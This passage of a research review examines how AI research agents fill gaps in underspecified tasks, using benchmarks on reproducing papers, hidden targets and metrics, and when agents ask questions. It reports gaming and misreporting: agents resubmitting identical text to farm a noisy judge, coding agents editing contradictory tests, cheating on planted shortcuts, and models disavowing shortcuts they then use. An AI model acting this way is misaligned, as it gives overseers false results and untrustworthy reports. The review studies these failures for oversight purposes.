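An agent that designs both a method and its test may also choose an easy test. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked a research agent to build benchmarks, then tested Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the design, on them. Claude scored 98.0 out of 100 on the benchmark the agent designed without human direction. On two others, it scored 83.1 and 90.7 when a person had stated the aim in one sentence, and 65.9 and 84.4 when a person had supplied a detailed specification and a list of sources. The undirected result comes from a single run in which the agent also picked the subject, so the subject may explain part of the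 difference.

Arcadia's agents had an easier design problem. The researchers had decided what to measure and supplied a working attack, so the agents mainly had to strengthen it. They could tell whether a new attack was stronger by checking if it removed more backdoors. A benchmark for research ability has no such simple check, and Li and colleagues needed separate reviews to catch tasks that were faulty or gave away their answers.

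The agents didn't hide their new metrics, but their submissions became hard to understand. One title late in the run included "meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0". This seems to mean that the result completed a two-by-two comparison, which would show how much one ingredient, "meta", helped the method to generalise. The agent had recorded its choice, but a researcher would have had to learn the run's vocabulary to find it. One reader of Arcadia's account suggested having a second agent rebuild each solution from written instructions, so that the first would have to write clearly.

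### An essay with a noisy judge

The third task was to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude had "parasitised" the AI safety community, meaning that researchers were adopting Claude's opinions about AI safety through conversations with it. Language models judged the post on several criteria. The experimenters hoped the agents would keep adding evidence, but after about 150 submissions the content had barely changed, and most edits affected only wording or sentence order.

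The agents had realized that the scores were noisy. One noted that the judge had given the same content 5.75 and 3.0. The judge's scores for all the drafts ranged from 3.0 to 7.33, so much of the apparent difference between drafts could have been chance. All the agents eventually resubmitted the same text, hoping for a higher score.

The researchers intervened three times. First, they posted comments asking the agents to try new things, and the agents made a slightly larger edit before going back to resubmitting. Next, the researchers changed the weights of the scoring criteria. The agents worked out that half the score now came from a model that debated the post, ran debates on local models, concluded that these were noisy too, and went back to resubmitting. Finally, the researchers supplied a draft that one of them was writing independently. The agents submitted it, saw that it scored poorly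 and dropped it.

Before the first intervention, agents that resubmitted were again filling a gap, because they had been told to maximise the score but not how. Afterwards, resubmitting went against an instruction, although that instruction conflicted with the original one. The agents acted as if the original took priority, and nothing in the account shows that they were told otherwise.

Telling agents what takes priority can work very well in a simpler setting. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave agents short coding tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification. Five of seven models cheated in 65% to 100% of episodes, either by editing the test or by writing code to satisfy it. When the instructions said that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, no model cheated in any of 280 episodes. But the two Claude models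 had not cheated without that instruction either, so the experiment can't show whether it would have changed the behaviour of Arcadia's Claude agents.

General warnings help much less. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and told agents in half the runs not to use leaked or duplicated data. Cheating fell only from 60.2% to 54.0% of runs. A reader of Arcadia's account had a similar experience in a personal project. They told Claude that its true goal was a hidden test set and that the visible validation score was only a proxy, but the last 13 submissions were still variations of one algorithm with different random seeds. The instructions also required 20 submissions, so Claude may have run out of better things to submit.

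Arcadia's researchers point out that they fixed the conclusion in advance and asked for evidence on one side only, a flaw in the task that may have suggested to the agents that misrepresentation was acceptable. This could explain why the behaviour was so widespread, but it can't be the whole explanation. An agent in the synthetic concepts run and some of the agents that Chen and colleagues monitored also farmed noise, and neither task prescribed a conclusion.

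### The same choices on a second run

The team repeated the backdoor task with one fewer agent and everything else unchanged. The new agents also found that the metric was saturated, built stronger attacks and tried similar methods. The repeat of the essay task used Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Claude Fable 5, lasted 16 hours instead of six and had no interventions, yet the agents again resubmitted identical text. Without anyone suggesting it, both groups of essay agents also looked into Inspect, an open-source framework for testing AI models, calculated what share of its code changes Claude had written, and made that their main evidence.

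Running an experiment twice won't expose an arbitrary choice if agents fill the gap the same way each time, because the results will agree and the choice will look like part of the method. The agreement shows that the agents choose consistently, but it doesn't show that another defensible choice would give the same result. The evidence covers only Claude models and one repeat of each of two tasks, so we can't tell how general the pattern is.

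One agent in the repeated essay run changed course after a restart cleared its context. It stopped resubmitting rivals' work and collected data from the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, but it went back to chasing the score after losing first place on the leaderboard. The effect of the restart fits an experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), where models played ten games of Wordle with memory between games and a way to find the hidden answer. A model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. But the agent's relapse suggests that clearing the context helps only until the leaderboard gives the agent a new reason to chase the score.

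### How much a check-in can reveal

Check-ins revealed gaming in a run that the supervisor had praised and real work in the repeated essay run, which the supervisor had written off. Arcadia's researchers suspect that people who already have a view of a run tend to search the logs for what they expect to find.

There is good evidence that questioning a copy of an agent can recover facts missing from its reports. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) questioned copies of agents at several points in 37 coding tasks. The copies correctly answered 93.6% of questions about the state of the work, such as failed attempts and remaining risks, compared with 52.0% for a model that read only the agents' reports. The full record could confirm these answers, but an agent's goal is harder to verify.

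Models do sometimes admit to behaviour that their users would not want. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that models that had cheated on its tasks disavowed such strategies when asked. But a model can still use a strategy it disavows. In Ozer and Nti's experiments, GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut when asked about hypothetical dilemmas, then cheated in 86% of its coding episodes.

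A reader of Arcadia's account objected to the method on similar grounds, arguing that a model's answer to a direct question partly reflects what it predicts the questioner wants to hear. That makes the answer weak evidence compared with several hundred submissions, which record what the agents did. The reader also argued that asking an agent how it would behave without a competition is itself a strong cue. The check-in question goes to a copy of the agent, so the cue shouldn't affect the rest of the run, but it may well affect the answer and therefore the score.

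Arcadia's researchers accept that a model can lie in a check-in and advise against relying on it too heavily. They used low scores to decide which parts of a run to examine, and the submissions could then confirm what the agent had said. Submitting more than ten nearly identical configurations in a row, for example, is evidence of noise-farming whatever the agent says about its goal. High scores are a weakness of the method because an agent that games the metric but describes its work as sincere research would give nobody a reason to examine its run. The researchers do not report whether any agent scored well in a check-in when its submissions already looked like score-farming, so the check-in's rate of missed cases is unknown.

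## Rebuilding published results from the methods description

Anthropic's and Arcadia's experiments had no known right answer, so nobody could count how often an agent filled a gap wrongly. Published studies make such a count possible. An agent given a paper's data and methods description, but not its code, should reproduce the published results wherever the description is complete and the agent follows it. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tried this with 48 papers from economics and political science.

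### Blank tables and hidden results

The Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published social science, had already classified all 48 papers as fully reproducible, meaning that running the original code on the original data gives the published numbers. If a result rebuilt from the methods description differs from the published one, an error in the original is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

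A language model first read each paper and wrote a structured description of its methods, covering the data sources, cleaning steps, sample restrictions, regression equations and control variables. It was told to leave out all results and, when defining variables, to infer nothing the paper did not state. Another step copied each results table with the numbers removed. The agent received the description, the blank tables and the least processed version of the data, and wrote a Python script to fill in each table. None of the original code was mainly in Python (most was in Stata or R), so an agent that remembered some of it would still have had to translate it.

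Kohler and colleagues had to hide the published results because agents that could see them in early versions of the set-up often copied the numbers. The researchers therefore scanned the agents' logs for forbidden files and websites, and checked the scripts for numbers that had not been computed from the data.

Where the description was incomplete or ambiguous, the agents could make "reasonable assumptions based on common practice in the field", which they were to note briefly in code comments. Only someone who opens the script would see these comments. The study also does not report how often agents left them, so it measures how well agents guess but not how often they guess silently.

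### How close the agents came

Kohler and colleagues tested four models from around early 2026 in seven combinations of model and scaffold, the software through which a model reads files and runs code. Of the coefficients the agents produced, between 75% and 91% had the same sign as the original. The lower figure is only seven points above the 68% that always guessing "positive" would have achieved. These shares also leave out coefficients that an agent failed to produce. The best system produced 86% of the coefficients it should have estimated, so it got the right sign for roughly 78% of the full set.

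GPT-5.4 had both the highest score, 91% with the OpenCode scaffold, and the lowest, 75% with the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. With OpenCode, it made more than twice as many tool calls as the other systems and read many more files. Some of its better guesses may come from looking at the data more carefully, but the comparison can't establish this.

The second measure was the distance between the new and the original coefficient, in units of the original standard error:

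d = |b_new − b_original| / SE_original.

Over 80% of the best system's coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence interval (d ≤ 1.96), as did more than half of the worst system's.

This is a lenient test. A confidence interval allows for the fact that a new sample would give a different estimate, but the agents had the original sample, and applying the same method to the same data should give d = 0. A result can also lose its statistical significance and still pass. Suppose the original coefficient is 0.50 with a standard error of 0.20, which makes it significant at 2.5 standard errors from zero. A new estimate of 0.20 passes because it is 1.5 standard errors from the original (d = 1.5), but with the same standard error it is only one standard error from zero. For the strongest systems, more than 40% of the coefficients they produced matched the originals exactly after rounding.

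Kohler and colleagues also graded each number by its percentage difference from the original. An A means less than 2%, a B less than 20%, and an E at least 60% or the wrong sign. Averaged over whole tables, the best systems earned an A on about a quarter and an A or B on about 60%. Many of the largest errors were unit mismatches, such as an agent reporting cents where the paper reports dollars. The description left the unit unspecified, but the choice doesn't change the conclusion.

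### Tracing an error to the paper or to the agent

When a result fell short, another agent compared the original code with the new code and described what differed. A language model then compared the original code with the paper, the paper with the extracted description, and the description with the new code. For each pair, it judged whether the second agreed with the first, contradicted it, or left something out.

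These verdicts roughly match the distinction between filling a gap and departing from an instruction. The agent had a gap to fill if the code contains a step that the paper omits, and it departed from its instructions if the paper describes the step and the agent did something else. The authors' code can also contradict their paper, in which case an agent that follows the paper gets the "wrong" answer even though it was the authors who departed from what they described.

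Kohler and colleagues attributed the largest share of differences to incomplete or incorrect descriptions of the code in the papers. Agent errors were the second-largest cause, and missing data and faulty extraction accounted for much of the rest. Agent errors made up a markedly smaller share for the strongest systems.

The tracing is good at finding differences but much less reliable at identifying the source of an error. Kohler and colleagues checked 53 differences by hand and confirmed that 49 were meaningful. Of the 49 labels for the source of the error, they judged 33 correct, 6 incorrect and 10 uncertain. Two people independently reviewed the same 27 cases and gave the source label the same verdict in only 13.

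The results also depend on which model does the judging. On a set of 334 differences, GPT-5.4 attributed 32.6% to the agent and Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 44.6%. Agent error may have been the largest single category by Claude's count, since all other sources combined made up 55.4%. The papers clearly had many gaps, but it is less certain that these gaps caused more of the differences than the agents did.

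For one table in a political science paper, the original code used a specialised mediation routine, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Claude Code replaced it with a simple difference between treatment effects, Codex with a pooled regression, and OpenCode with differences in means for each round of the experiment. The judge found that Claude Code had contradicted the methods description, but attributed the other two substitutions to an omission in the paper. These verdicts are hard to reconcile because all three had the same description, taken from the paper.

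### Party codes and F-statistics

Kohler and colleagues give three examples of a missing detail that two systems filled in differently. The letters in brackets are the grades for the whole table in which the detail appeared.

| Detail missing from the paper | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | Original analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for Democrats in the party variable | 100 (C) | 200 (B) | 200 |
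| Survey codes for supporting the Democrats | A1 and A2 (D) | A4 and A5 (B) | A4 and A5 |
| Type of F-statistic | default of a Python package (D) | Kleibergen-Paap, rebuilt by hand (B) | Kleibergen-Paap, from Stata |

The party codes have only one right answer. An agent that takes 100 to mean Democrat when the data use 200 studies the wrong politicians. Datasets on the US Congress commonly use 100 for Democrats, so an agent following "common practice in the field" could easily have chosen it. The agent could also have checked by looking up the code of a politician whose party it knew.

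The F-statistic is a choice between real alternatives. In an instrumental-variables regression, economists estimate the effect of one variable using another, the instrument, that shifts it. The F-statistic measures whether the instrument shifts it strongly enough, and a common rule of thumb requires a value above 10. With a single instrument,

F = (π / SE(π))²,

where π is the instrument's estimated effect on the variable it shifts. The result depends on how the standard error is calculated. If π is 0.4, a standard error of 0.10 gives F = 16 and one of 0.16 gives F = 6.25. The instrument passes in the first case and fails in the second. The Kleibergen-Paap version allows for errors that vary in size or are correlated within groups, which other versions may not.

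The authors probably never thought of reporting the Kleibergen-Paap statistic as a choice, because their Stata command did it automatically. An agent working in Python gets different defaults. Alignment researchers face the same problem when an agent rewrites an experiment with another library, because the new library may have different defaults for settings that neither the paper nor the original code mentions.

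### Correct guesses that conceal gaps

In the first two examples, OpenCode had no more information about the coding than Claude Code, but it guessed correctly. In the third, it worked out which statistic the authors had probably used. There was therefore no error to trace at these points, and the tracing step recorded no gap, even though the papers were just as incomplete.

Kohler and colleagues warn that this affects any comparison between systems. A system with fewer errors traced to the papers did not encounter fewer gaps. It resolved more of them in the way the authors had. If a paper has G gaps that affect its results and an agent guesses each one correctly with probability q, the expected number of visible gaps is

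V = G(1 − q).

If a paper's methods description has 20 gaps, an agent that fills each one correctly half the time will reveal ten of them through its errors, on average, and an agent that is right 90% of the time will reveal two. The weaker agent would also reveal two gaps in a more careful paper with only four. Someone who sees two errors can't tell the careful paper from the careless one without knowing how often the agent guesses right.

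When OpenCode picks the same version of the F-statistic as the paper, the reproduction succeeds and readers have no reason to ask whether the instrument would pass under another version. This is convenient for anyone who only wants the published number, but less convenient for anyone who wants to know how much that number depends on choices the paper doesn't mention.

An agent might also guess correctly because it remembers the paper from its training. Kohler and colleagues compared five papers published before the models' knowledge cutoff with five published after it and found no significant difference in grades, but ten papers are too few to rule out memory. If memory contributes, the agents will guess less accurately on new experiments than on published ones.

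A small test gives some indication of how much agents can fill in. For ten papers, Kohler and colleagues replaced the structured description with ordinary prose that left out the exact table layout and the separate specification for each column. Grades fell by about a third of a step on average, no more than they varied between repeated runs. But the prose still had to name the variables, sample filters and estimators wherever the paper did, so the test removed few of the details the results depend on.

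### Repeated runs of the same agent

Kohler and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex three times each on 20 of the papers. Grades were stable, with the best and worst runs at most one grade apart for more than 80% of tables. Coefficients were much less stable, and two runs of the same system gave estimates of the same coefficient that differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error in 25% to 32% of cases.

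Both findings can be true because a grade covers a wide range and averages over many numbers. Suppose the published coefficient is 5.0, with a standard error of 0.2, and one run gives 4.7 and the next 5.3. Each is 6% off and earns a B, but the two estimates are three standard errors apart. Two runs can also earn the same low grade for different mistakes. Some of the variation may again come from units, if one run works in dollars and the next in cents.

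The stable grade offers little reassurance to a reader with a single run, because it measures how close the agent usually comes to a known answer. When the answer is unknown, the reader has only the coefficient, and another run might well have given a significantly different one.

### Removing functions from machine-learning code

*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) introduces AutoExperiment, a similar test for machine learning. An agent receives a research paper, the paper's code with n important functions removed, and the command that runs the experiment. It has to write the missing functions, run the experiment and reproduce the published result. With n = 1 the agent repairs a nearly complete program, and as n grows the task approaches writing the experiment from the paper alone.

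Success fell rapidly as Kim and colleagues increased the number of removed functions from one to five. Some decline is inevitable, since every function has to work. If an agent had an 80% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, it would succeed 80% of the time with one function missing and 33% (0.8⁵) with five. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, all from 2024 or early 2025, so the success rates are weak evidence about current agents.

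Removing a function makes the task harder because the agent has more code to write and loses settings that the paper may not mention. The success rate doesn't separate these two difficulties. It also counts a defensible implementation that gives a clearly different number as a failure, just like a bug, whereas Kohler and colleagues at least try to tell the two apart. The remaining code does help the agent, though, because it shows what inputs a missing function takes and what the rest of the program needs from it.

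Kim and colleagues also found that agents did much better when they had five attempts and only one had to succeed. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of five succeeds 67% of the time. But five attempts are only useful to someone who can recognise the right one. In AutoExperiment, the right attempt is the one that matches the published result. A new experiment has no published result to match, so an agent might keep the attempt with the best score, as Anthropic's agents did with their seeds.

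### Experiments with no original

Anthropic built its automated researchers partly to take over well-specified problems so that people could spend more time on vaguer ones. The papers that Kohler and colleagues used suggest that it is hard to specify a problem well. They had appeared in respected journals and passed a human reproduction check, yet omitted how the data coded political parties. An alignment problem can likewise have a precise goal and score while most of the procedure is unspecified.

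The accuracy figures carry over less well to the alignment runs. The agents in these reproductions followed an established method and could not see the result they were meant to reach. Agents in the alignment runs developed new methods and saw a score after each attempt, so their choices could depend on the score. Economists also have stronger conventions about standard errors than alignment researchers have about, for example, how to prompt a model for a confession, so "common practice" gives an agent less guidance in alignment work.

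Error tracing depends even more on having an original, because it starts from a wrong number and compares two sets of code. A new experiment has neither a known number nor a second set of code. One substitute is to give the same specification to several agents and look for differences. Suppose that a gap has two reasonable options and each agent independently picks the more popular one with probability q. The chance that k agents do not all agree is

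1 − q^k − (1 − q)^k.

If agents choose independently between two options, picking one with probability q, two agents will disagree 50% of the time when q is 0.5, but only 18% when q is 0.9. With five agents, at least two would disagree 41% of the time when q is 0.9. Comparing agents' choices is therefore a weaker check when they tend to choose the same option, as Arcadia's did. Real agents are also not independent. Kohler and colleagues found that their systems, especially those from the same developer, earned the same grades more often than expected by chance.

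Alignment researchers can still use the original method on finished experiments. They could give an agent the written description without the code, then compare the agent's program with the original line by line, even if the results agree. Unlike tracing only the failures, this would reveal correct guesses as well as wrong ones. It requires the original code, as did Cooney and colleagues' check of the linear-probe study.

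## Tasks with the target or the metric removed

The gaps in those published papers were accidental, so researchers had to find each one and then decide whether the paper or the agent was responsible. Other groups create the gap themselves by deleting a detail from a complete task, so they know where the gap is and what the original text said. They then run the same agent on both versions.

### Two versions of each task

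*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks modelled on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. The agent receives a description and some data, trains a model and submits predictions. The researchers hid what to predict in 51 tasks and how the predictions would be scored in another 61.

To hide the metric, a language model removed the sentence that named it and substituted a phrase such as "a standard evaluation procedure for this task". Everything else stayed the same. Hiding the target also required a plausible decoy. The researchers renamed the true target column val_1 or val_2 and gave the other name to the decoy, which contained the same values in a different order. They chose that order to follow other features in the data and added noise until a standard model could predict both columns about equally well. The difference in predictability was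 below 0.10 in 44 of the 51 tasks.

Reviewers and language models then checked that each edited task still allowed at least two reasonable readings and that the choice between them mattered. The original scoring program graded both versions. For the target tasks, the score was

max(0, (agent − baseline) / (best known result − baseline)).

The five models were Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5.

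### The bike rental task

In one contest, the task is to predict the number of bikes rented each hour. The original data include eight conditions, such as season, temperature and humidity, and three rental figures: casual riders, registered riders and the total, called "count". In the full description, "count" is the target.

In the ambiguous version, the conditions become f_01 to f_08, count becomes val_1, and the decoy is val_2. The columns for casual and registered riders are gone. The description refers to the target only as a "value", and the sample submission has a column called "prediction".

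Gemini 3 Flash treated val_1 and val_2 as the casual and registered rider counts and trained a model on their sum. The submission was valid but scored 0.692, compared with 0.937 on the full task. When the agent could ask a question first, it found out which column to use and scored 0.937 again.

A simple check would have cast doubt on the guess, though it makes sense to anyone who remembers the original data. The two columns contain exactly the same set of values, which is very unlikely if they count two different groups of riders. Their sum is also twice the true count on average, but someone reading the submitted file couldn't tell this without already knowing roughly how many bikes were rented.

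A missing metric can lower scores in a similar way, even when the target stays the same. In a contest to predict which requests for free pizza succeed, the metric was AUROC, which measures how well predictions rank the requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wasn't told this and submitted only zeros and ones, which discards most of the ranking. Its score fell from 0.589 to 0.340, then rose to 0.609 when it could ask.

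### Noticing a gap and reporting it

All five models did worse when the target was missing.

| Model | Score, full task | Score, target hidden | Score after one question | Wrong target when hidden | Noted the gap explicitly while working | Stated its choice in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 43% | 64% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 47% | 0% | 50% |
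| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 59% | 2% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 39% | 42% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 63% | 30% | 69% |

The share of wrong targets is a poor measure of skill, because an agent that picks at random between two equally plausible columns will be wrong half the time. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were wrong in about 70% of their valid submissions. They may sometimes have combined the columns, as Gemini did with the bike data, which is wrong whichever column is the true target.

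Gemini 3 Flash explicitly noted the missing target in 64% of its runs but never presented its choice as an assumption the user could correct. Across all models, at most 4% of final answers did so. Stoisser and colleagues therefore describe the failures as silent, but many answers named the column the agent had used. A reader who knew the data could have caught the mistake from that, although the answer didn't mention that another column was equally plausible. The choice was completely silent in 25% to 88% of runs, depending on the model.

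Agents were much less likely to notice a missing metric. Four of the five models never acknowledged it while working, and the fifth did so only vaguely, in 9% of runs. Scores, which ranged from 0.11 to 0.31 on the full tasks, fell by 0.04 to 0.09.

Stoisser and colleagues report silent failures in 16% to 62% of runs with the metric hidden, but this range combines two problems. In 5% to 18% of runs, the agent optimised a plausible but unintended metric. In another 8% to 49%, it barely tried, for instance by submitting the same number every time. For four of the five models, the share of these low-effort runs hardly changed when the agent could ask about the metric, so the missing metric probably wasn't their main cause. The 5% to 18% range is therefore a better estimate of how often agents chose the wrong metric.

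### One question before modelling

In the third condition, the agent could inspect the data and then either ask one question of fewer than 50 words or write "NONE". Another model answered truthfully but told the agent only what it had asked. The share of wrong targets fell to between 2% and 24%, and scores recovered much of their loss.

This shows that agents can use the missing information, but not that they can identify when they need it. Inviting them to ask hints that something may be missing, and the agents often asked when nothing was. On target tasks, they asked in 94% to 100% of the ambiguous versions and in 51% to 100% of the complete ones. Most of Claude Haiku 4.5's unnecessary questions were about style.

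Stoisser and colleagues then tried a stricter instruction. They told agents to ask only if they could not solve the task from the description and data, and warned that unnecessary questions would be penalised. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked in 94% of cases with a missing target, 70% of cases with a missing metric and none of the complete tasks. GPT-5.4 asked about a missing target in only 33% of cases and never asked about a missing metric.

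The agents may have asked no questions partly because they were following instructions. An agent can train a model and submit predictions without knowing the metric, so it could reasonably conclude that the task was solvable and that a question would count as unnecessary. A researcher who tells an agent to ask only when it is stuck may get the same result, because a missing metric rarely stops anyone from working.

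### Classing a gap by its effect

Ambig-DS relies on reviewers to judge whether a gap matters, whereas *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses agents' behaviour. The researchers took long tasks from three benchmarks covering office work, software repair and the use of online tools. A language model picked out details that seemed likely to cause failure if removed and that an agent would struggle to guess. It then deleted one or two of them from each task, and the researchers ran agents on the incomplete tasks.

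Suppose an agent attempts the task n times, succeeds c times and ends in k different states, where a state records which parts of the task it got right. The class of the deletion depends on c and k:

- **outcome-critical** if c = 0, so every attempt fails;
- **divergent** if c > 0 and k > 1, so the outcome varies;
- **benign** if c > 0 and k = 1, so every attempt succeeds.

"Outcome-critical" has a narrower meaning here than "reasonable alternatives would change the conclusion." A choice of metric that reverses the result in half the runs would be classed as divergent rather than outcome-critical.

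The final set has 285 variants: 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. Pu and colleagues chose this mix, so it doesn't show how common each class is in practice.

The labels also depend on the agents. An agent with a 20% chance of success on each attempt will fail three times in a row 51% of the time, which will make the gap look outcome-critical. Some agents are better at working around a gap. On the software tasks labelled outcome-critical, GPT-5.2 never succeeded without help, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of them within three attempts.

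Pu and colleagues identify a fourth class and remove it. If every attempt reaches the same "wrong" result, and a judge model finds that this result satisfies the shortened description, they conclude that the deletion has created a new task. In their example, a request for all users aged 18 to 34 loses its age range and becomes a request for all users. Removing such cases makes sense in a test of whether agents can recover missing information. In research, these may be the most dangerous gaps, because every agent gives the same valid answer to a question the researcher did not mean to ask.

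In a test with Gemini 3 Flash on office tasks, agents succeeded 29.6% of the time when a detail was missing, but 19.2% when a vague phrase like "the file" replaced it. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase encourages agents to make confident assumptions, while an obvious gap may prompt them to ask a question. If the same holds for experiments, telling an assistant to "use an appropriate metric" could be worse than not mentioning a metric at all.

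The agents could also put questions to a simulated user who knew the deleted details. Averaged over the models, the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts was:

| Tasks | Complete description | Detail deleted | Detail deleted, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online tools | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| Office work | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| Software repair | 91% | 73% | 79% |

The models differed greatly in how often they asked. On software repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 gained the most on those tasks, but on the online-tool tasks it gained less than half as much per question as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

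### Detecting, asking and using the answer

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separates three skills an agent needs to benefit from asking a question. The agent must detect that details are missing, ask for useful ones and use the answers. The study tested agents on these skills with 500 shortened software bug reports. The models it tested are now old, but the distinction between the skills is still useful.

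The models were weakest at detecting when a report was underspecified. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on 44% of the shortened reports when told only that it could ask, and on 18% when told that questions were critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, however strongly the instructions encouraged it. Requiring questions raised performance by up to 74% over runs without them. The Claude Sonnet models asked better questions because they explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Qwen 3 Coder also had trouble using the answers. It would ask which files to change, then search for them anyway after being told.

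Newer models still have trouble detecting what a user has left out. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), where agents operate a computer for simulated users, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases that involved looking up information, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked, 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already stated.

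Agents seem especially unlikely to ask about rules. When *AM-Bench* removed the restrictions from a task, agents completed it about as often (77.5% of runs, compared with 77.0% before), but they respected the restrictions in only 4.7% of runs, down from 98.7%. The benchmark's estimates suggest that answering the agents' questions would have raised full success by 24.1 points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 points when the restrictions were. Research relies on many unwritten rules, such as the convention against choosing a model by its test score, and an agent that breaks one can still produce a complete report, though it is hard to blame the agent if it never saw the rule.

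### The cost of a question in a long run

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) penalizes agents both for never asking questions, since they will sometimes guess wrong, and for asking about everything, since that saves the user little work. The score is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of questions that address a real gap and R is the share of gaps the agent resolves. An agent that resolves four of five gaps but needs 50 questions to do it scores only 14.5%.

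Whether a single question is worthwhile depends on what a wrong guess would cost. If the agent's default is right with probability q, a wrong choice costs L and a question costs C, it should ask when

(1 − q)·L > C.

Suppose a wrong metric would waste a 16-hour run and the agent's default is right 80% of the time. Using the default then loses an average of 3.2 hours, so it is worth waiting ten minutes for an answer, but not stopping at midnight until someone arrives at nine. Many runs of automated alignment research last overnight or for several days, and several agents may each have questions. The 3.2-hour estimate also holds only if someone notices a wrong choice and repeats the run. If nobody does, the run produces a false result, and avoiding that may justify even a nine-hour wait.

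Agents ask fewer questions when told the user is busy. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that its user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions across 300 runs, and its average progress on the tasks rose by 16.7 points. When told a supervisor was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points, so the extra 142 questions added only 8.9 points.

The obvious solution is for the agent to ask all its questions at the start. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of early answers by supplying the missing information at different points in a run. On online-tool tasks with an unclear goal, agents that learned the goal a tenth of the way through succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time. This fell to 50% when they learned it at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths, which was about the same as never learning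 it. Success declined much less steeply in software repair, where even a late answer helped. In a separate test on office tasks, when GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions, they asked the first one about halfway through on average.

Some gaps become visible only once work has begun. Trinh and colleagues designed their tasks to have gaps of this kind, and Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of those in database tasks when it could explore the data but only 11% from the description alone. An alignment researcher could answer questions about the goal and metric before leaving for the night, but probably couldn't anticipate that a probe would flag fiction as deceptive.

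Early choices can also be hard to reverse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents abandoned their most ambitious research targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on.

### The case for sensible defaults

Many gaps don't require a clarifying question. On the benign online-tool tasks, agents succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without asking. When the metric was hidden and GPT-5.4 couldn't ask about it, the model still aimed for the intended one in 72% of runs, compared with 79% when it could ask. The conventional default is often a good guess, and using it makes results easier to compare with earlier work.

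The user may not know the answer either. In one *PersonaCUABench* task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and every run failed. An agent that had checked the available data and used 2024 might have done better.

A default is most useful when the agent reports it, because the user can then change it. Reporting a default disrupts the work far less than stopping to ask, and the agent can record many such choices in a decision log. The agents in Ambig-DS could have presented their chosen target as an assumption, but almost never did. Training may help agents decide whether to ask. Trinh and colleagues improved both the questions and the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter model, and *CLEAT* (2026) reports a trained agent that judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of cases.

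### Missing metrics in alignment research

Alignment requests often leave the evaluation objective unstated, as the one-sentence probe request did. Anthropic's researchers avoided this in August by setting the benchmarks in advance. In Arcadia's account of its runs, *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the agents also had a metric, but built harder ones when the original proved too easy.

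The target can be just as unclear. Suppose a dataset records both whether a statement was false and whether the model had been told to deceive. An agent asked to "predict deception" could use either column, much as the agents in Ambig-DS could use val_1 or val_2. The columns in Ambig-DS had no meaningful names, which made guessing artificially hard. The names in the deception dataset would make guessing easier, but they might also make one reading seem so natural that the agent never considers the other.

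In all these benchmarks, the right answer is known because someone removed it from the task. *Into the Unknown* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of research agents, which usually grade a submission against work a person has already done. In a new alignment experiment, the researcher may not have decided what counts as success. AUROC might suit a comparison of detection methods, but a company that monitors millions of conversations needs to know how many lies a probe catches when it flags only 1% of honest answers. If the researcher hasn't decided yet, a question from the agent can still prompt them to do so before seeing the results.

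The figures on lost performance don't carry over to alignment because they measure distance from a known answer. The figures on noticing and reporting are more relevant because they require only that there was a choice to make. Pu and colleagues' classes could also be adapted by asking whether several agents reach the same conclusion instead of whether they succeed. But agreement may only reflect a shared default, as in Arcadia's repeated runs, so someone would still have to run the experiment with another metric.

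## Machine learning reproductions under a compute limit

Even when a specification has no gaps, the experiment may not fit on the available hardware. The agent then has to do less than the specification requires, and it usually chooses what to give up. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 30 runs, each an attempt to reproduce one well-known machine-learning paper under such limits.

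### Fitting an experiment into a budget

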